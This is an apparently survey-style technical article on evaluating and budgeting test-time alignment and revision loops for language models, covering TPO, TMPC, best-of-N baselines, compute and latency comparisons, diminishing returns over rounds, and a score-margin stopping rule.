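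The evaluator should test these measures before relying on them. This can be done by taking a good guide, deleting the section on stings, changing a quantity and inserting a contradiction, then counting how often each measure detects the faults. Wang and colleagues tested their translation measure this way by deleting sentences. But planted faults tend to be more obvious than real ones, so a measure that detects them may still miss subtler mistakes.

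### Making the comparison fair

Length can affect all of these measures, and model judges often favour longer answers. This probably explains why TPO's raw win rate rose so much more than its length-controlled win rate in the original tests. A simpler control is to ask both procedures for the same number of words and check the actual lengths, though answers of equal length can still contain padding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length during training didn't cure overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

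People should then compare the responses without knowing which procedure produced them. Pan and colleagues set a good example by shuffling the essays, giving each one to three qualified readers, and never letting a reader grade two versions of the same essay. When readers compare two versions directly, the order should be random. A model judge should compare each pair in both orders, since *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that judges can favour a response because of its position.

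People would need to compare about 780 pairs of responses to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55 per cent from an even split. They also overlook errors, because few will look up every figure or remember on page 10 what page 2 recommended, and fluent writing can make a false claim more convincing. Their preferences should therefore supplement the checks of facts and consistency.

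The last requirement is a baseline with equal computation. The frozen model should write $N$ independent responses, using as much computation as the procedure under test, including its criticism and scoring, and the same scorer should pick one. This comparison shows whether planning or revision improves on selection alone. But if the quality of the chosen response peaks at a smaller $N$, a procedure could beat best-of-100 and still lose to best-of-20. The evaluator should try several values of $N$, up to the one that uses equal computation, and choose between them on separate prompts. TPO's comparison seems to have avoided this problem, because best-of-60 did better against TPO than best-of-30 did.

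## Setting the number of rounds and the compute budget

A comparison at equal computation needs a way to count what each procedure uses. The count starts with the calls to the language model, which write the first responses, the criticisms and the rewrites, and then adds the calls to the scorer. Length matters as well. A common rule of thumb for one call is

$$\text{operations} \approx 2P \times (\text{tokens read} + \text{tokens written}),$$

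where $P$ is the number of weights in the model. The rule leaves out the extra work of attention over long prompts.

Prompts grow quickly when a revision loop keeps earlier drafts in the prompt. Suppose each draft has 600 words and the model rewrites it four times. If each prompt contains only the latest draft, the four prompts include 2,400 words of drafts in total. If each contains all the earlier drafts, as in Self-Refine, the total is 6,000.

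Waiting time, by contrast, depends mostly on how many stages have to run one after another, because independent calls can run at the same time if there is enough memory. A long prompt also adds less delay than a long output, because a model processes the tokens of a prompt together but generates its answer one token at a time.

### TPO and TMPC on one basis

TPO begins with $N$ responses, and each of its $D$ rounds takes two calls for criticism and $N$ rewrites, for a total of $N + D(N+2)$ calls. TMPC uses no written criticism. It begins with one response and writes $K$ more in each of $T$ rounds, for a total of $1 + TK$ calls.

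| Procedure | First responses | Rewrites | Criticism | Total calls | Stages in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMPC, three rounds of three | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| TPO, two rounds of three | 3 | 6 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| TPO, four rounds of three | 3 | 12 | 8 | 23 | 13 |
| TPO, two rounds of five | 5 | 10 | 4 | 19 | 7 |
| Best-of-60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues count 10 calls for TMPC and 10 for two rounds of TPO, and treat the two as using equal compute. Their TMPC count includes the first draft, but their TPO count, $2\times(2+3)$, leaves out the three first responses. Including them raises TPO's total from 10 to 13 at two rounds and from 20 to 23 at four. This correction favours TMPC. But some of TPO's calls produce criticisms, which may be much shorter than answers. If only complete responses count, TPO generates nine at two rounds and TMPC generates ten.

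### Running times

Wang and colleagues also timed the methods on a single long response from HH-RLHF, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the frozen model:

| Method | Seconds | Multiple of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 1 |
| GenARM (faster hardware) | 16 | – |
| RE-Control | 40 | 5 |
| TPO, two rounds | 90 | 11 |
| TMPC, three rounds | 108 | 14 |
| TPO, four rounds | 148 | 19 |
| ARGS | 363 | 45 |
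| RAIN | 1,930 | 241 |

GenARM's running time isn't comparable with those of the other methods, which ran on an RTX 6000 workstation card. GenARM needed more memory than that card has, so it ran on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip. Wang and colleagues say the H200 is a main reason for GenARM's low time.

TPO's times are probably longer than they would be in normal use. Its original code uses vLLM, which speeds up generation by handling many requests together. Wang and colleagues removed it, partly because their cards had too little memory and partly to make the timing fair to TMPC. Even then, the four-round version needed two cards.

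TPO with two rounds takes 17 per cent less wall-clock time than TMPC, although it makes more calls. With four rounds it takes 1.4 times as long as TMPC, while the paper's call counts would suggest twice as long. The second card makes this comparison uneven too.

ARGS is slow mainly because it uses a reward model to score every candidate for every token. With ten candidates per token, a 600-token answer takes 6,000 scores, while TMPC scores ten complete responses. RAIN is even slower than ARGS because it repeats its self-evaluation throughout the search.

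TMPC could run much faster. It took about 10.8 seconds per response, compared with 8 for the base model, so it probably generated the responses one after another. Wang and colleagues point out that the three responses in a round could be generated in parallel. At the same speed, four stages would then take about 43 seconds. Best-of-60 could finish in about 8 seconds on hardware that can generate 60 responses at once, although it would still generate six times as much text as TMPC.

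### When training becomes cheaper

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO takes 9.3 PFLOPs per query on a 70-billion-parameter model, where a PFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. They put DPO training on 64,000 examples at 72,840 PFLOPs. They conclude that TPO needs less than 0.01 per cent of the computation of training, but the division gives about 0.013 per cent. The bigger problem is that this compares one query with a training run that serves all later queries. The total costs meet at

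$$\frac{72{,}840}{9.3} \approx 7{,}800 \text{ queries}.$$

The true break-even point is somewhat higher because the DPO model also uses compute to answer each query. By the rule of thumb, a call that fills TPO's limit of 4,096 tokens takes 0.57 PFLOPs. Subtracting one such call from TPO's compute per query raises the break-even point to about 8,300 queries. A service with 1,000 queries a day reaches it in just over a week, and a person who asks 20 questions a day reaches it in nearly 14 months.

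Generating the training data could raise the break-even point further. To make the preference pairs, Li and colleagues had the model write five responses to each training query, about 320,000 in total. If each response had 2,048 tokens, this would take about 92,000 PFLOPs, more than the training itself. The break-even point would then be near 19,000 queries. All these estimates are rough because they use maximum lengths.

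The break-even point applies separately to each set of preferences. If ten groups of users had different preferences and sent 1,000 queries each, DPO would require training ten models, which would take 728,400 PFLOPs in total, whereas TPO would take 93,000 PFLOPs for all 10,000 queries.

This calculation also assumes that a reward model already exists. That is fair when comparing TPO with DPO, since both used the same existing one. For TMPC, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the same preference data as their DPO model, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model and making one pass. TMPC therefore needed nearly as much training as DPO, plus about ten times as much generation for every long answer. Someone with a single fixed preference and no suitable reward model would choose TMPC to get better answers rather than to save compute.

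### Where the gains stop

Most of the improvement in these loops comes early. In TPO, the first round brought the largest gain. Wang and colleagues ran TMPC on long responses with five combinations of settings and reward signals, and in every case the third round added less than half as much reward as the second. They say the reward converges around three rounds, but they report no fourth round for long responses. In translation, they ran more rounds, and the score fell slightly after the third.

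Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, found a similar limit when Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions with several constraints, such as a format, a length or words to include. In each round, the model first checks its answer for repetition and broken structure, then scores each constraint separately and edits only the parts that need work. GPT-4o-mini compared the revised answers with the originals, and their quality levelled off after about three rounds while the processing time kept growing. Park describes this growth as exponential, which is surprising for a loop that repeats the same kinds of call.

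Of Park's 30,000 final answers, 11,686 scored higher than their first drafts, and only those entered the quality comparison. In the other 61 per cent of cases, the loop used extra computation without raising the score, although some of those drafts may have had little left to fix. To measure what the separate checks contributed, Park also tested a version that checked all the constraints in one prompt. The program could then extract a usable score only 52.7 per cent of the time, down from 97.3, which is too unreliable for a stopping rule based on that score. The revised answers from this version won slightly less than half of the comparisons.

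### Vague and specific prompts over twelve turns

In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested four models over twelve turns on 50 problems each in research ideas, data-science code and competition mathematics. Some prompts were vague, such as asking the model to improve its last answer. Others named a goal, such as faster code or a more practical idea.

In code, the stronger models usually did best on the first turn. Claude Sonnet 4 began with a 90 per cent pass rate in one setting, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Under vague prompts, its programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. However, from the second turn on, the prompt contained only the previous output and the instruction, and a model that can't see the original task can easily change something the tests depend on. The drop is therefore a good reason to keep the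 task in the prompt, and only weak evidence against loops that do so.

In mathematics, the pattern was the opposite, and most of the new correct answers appeared between turns 8 and 12. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked the model to explain each step in more detail, accuracy at the last turn reached 76 per cent for Claude and 82 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When it asked for another method, accuracy often stayed below 20 per cent. It is odd that such a small model beat Claude on very hard problems. The grader, a Gemini model given the correct answers, may have been too lenient with long explanations.

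For research ideas, prompting for practicality brought models such as Claude close to the maximum feasibility score by the eighth turn. Prompting for novelty made early versions more original but later ones less feasible. Revising for one quality for too long can therefore damage another, and scoring only the targeted quality would not show the damage.

These results don't show that three rounds is a general limit. The TPO and TMPC curves for long responses measure quality with the same reward model that guided the search, Park's answers had at most 500 tokens, and Javaji and colleagues carried each new version into the next round whether or not it was better. The models also differ greatly in size, and stronger ones have since appeared. The clearest common factor is probably the information in the feedback. A vague instruction adds no new information after the first round, but a list of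 missed requirements can keep helping, as it did for Claude Opus 4.1 on RefineBench.

### Spending more on promising openings

A fixed budget can also go further if the procedure gives more of it to drafts that are likely to lead to a very high score. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, propose a way to find them. If only the best of $N$ completions matters, the value of an opening $s$ is

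$$V_N(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(R_1,\dots,R_N)\big] \approx \mu + \sigma E(N),$$

where $R_1,\dots,R_N$ are the rewards of the completions. $E(N)$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for 20 draws. The values $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a normal curve that fits the upper tail of the rewards. The rest of the distribution can have any shape.

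Suppose the rewards for completions of opening A are normally distributed with mean $\mu=1.0$ and standard deviation $\sigma=0.2$, and those for opening B are normally distributed with $\mu=0.7$ and $\sigma=0.5$. A single completion of A scores higher on average than one of B. But the best of 20 completions averages 1.37 for A and 1.63 for B, so B is the better choice if the compute budget allows 20 completions.

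Their method, Scaling-Law Guided search, works like this:

1. The frozen model writes $K$ openings of 100 tokens each.
2. It completes each opening $m$ times, and the reward model scores the results.
3. The program takes the top tenth of the scores for each opening and calculates which normal curve would have a tail with that mean and spread.
4. It predicts $V_N$ for each opening and spends the remaining $N-Km$ completions on the best one.
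5. It returns the highest-scoring response found at any stage.

The program can use the same prediction to divide a budget among several prompts. It samples a few responses to each prompt, then draws more for the prompts where extra samples should raise the best score the most.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 300 completions per problem, the best setting was three openings with 40 completions each. It reached a total reward of 59.5, compared with 36.9 for best-of-N. The top tenth of 40 scores is only four scores, which is very few for estimating a spread. Even so, with 500 completions, choosing by the predicted tail beat choosing by the average reward, 91.2 to 61.5.

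Li, Qian and Mou also claim that their search matched best-of-1,000 with half the budget on a 7-billion-parameter model. However, they report a total reward for best-of-1,000 of 337.9 in that comparison and 247.1 in another that apparently used the same model and problems, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

The evaluation measured reward, not the number of correct answers, even though the problems have known answers. Searching for extreme scores also increases the risk of overoptimisation. The method needs hundreds of completions to estimate the tail of the reward distribution, so a loop that generates only ten or twenty responses can't use it.

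### Drafting with a smaller model

Another way to save time is to have a small model write most of the text and a large one step in when necessary. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, do this for each step of a solution. The small model writes $n$ candidates for the next step, and the program adjusts the reward of each:

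$$\tilde r = r + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_B(y\mid x)}{\pi_S(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_B$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the large and small models give to the step $y$ after the text so far, $x$. The adjustment favours steps that the large model is more likely to write than the small model. The program picks a candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\tilde r)$ and keeps it if $\tilde r$ is at least 0.5. Otherwise the large model writes $n$ candidates of its own, and the program picks one by its ordinary reward.

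With $\beta=20$, a step's reward drops by only 0.035 if the large model gives it half the probability that the small model does. If the large model gives it 22,000 times less probability, a reward of 0.8 falls to 0.3 and the step is rejected. Many small differences in wording can add up to such a ratio over a long step, and Geuter and colleagues show a case where the program rejected a correct step for this reason.

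Checking a step takes the large model much less time than writing one, because it can process all the tokens together. In a test with four candidates per step, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model drafted for a 14-billion-parameter one, and the program kept 88 per cent of the drafted steps. The reported times and numbers of steps imply that a solution took about 15 seconds, compared with 21 when the large model wrote every candidate. This 28 per cent saving was the largest in the timing tests, and the smallest was about 17 per cent.

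The saving is modest because a 7-billion-parameter reward model must still score every candidate, and the program spends compute twice on rejected steps. Each of the three models also had its own graphics processor, so finishing sooner doesn't necessarily cost less. Geuter and colleagues prove that the method approaches the ideal reweighted distribution, but at $\beta=20$ and rewards of up to 1, their sufficient condition requires more than $10^{17}$ candidates per step. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and it comes from mathematics and science questions with a scorer for single steps, which is rarely available for long prose.

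### A stopping rule that keeps the best version

A new record score is poor evidence that a loop is still improving its answers. Suppose a program starts with three responses, adds three per round, and all of them are equally good. The chance that round $k$ contains the highest score so far is $1/(k+1)$, or one in two for the first round, one in three for the second and one in four for the third. A sensible rule therefore requires more than a slightly higher score:

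1. Save the best of the first responses.
2. Revise the saved version, with the original request and specific feedback in the prompt.
3. Replace the saved version only if a new one beats its score by a set margin and still meets every requirement that the saved one met.
4. Stop when the saved version passes a complete set of checks, after two rounds in a row without a replacement, or when another round would exceed the budget.
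5. Return the saved version.

Suppose the margin is 0.2, the best first response scores 3.1, and the best new versions in three rounds score 3.9, 4.0 and 3.7. The program saves the version from the first round, keeps it through the next two rounds, and returns it. A loop that returned its latest version would return the one that scored 3.7.

The margin should reflect the scorer's errors, which a developer can estimate by scoring pairs of responses that people consider equally good and measuring how far apart the scores usually are. To set the maximum number of rounds, the developer can run the loop for more rounds than seem necessary on a sample of typical prompts. A separate judge then compares the version saved after each round with best-of-N using the same amount of compute. Once revision no longer beats best-of-N, the remaining compute is better used to generate independent responses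 to the original request, which aren't influenced by a faulty draft.
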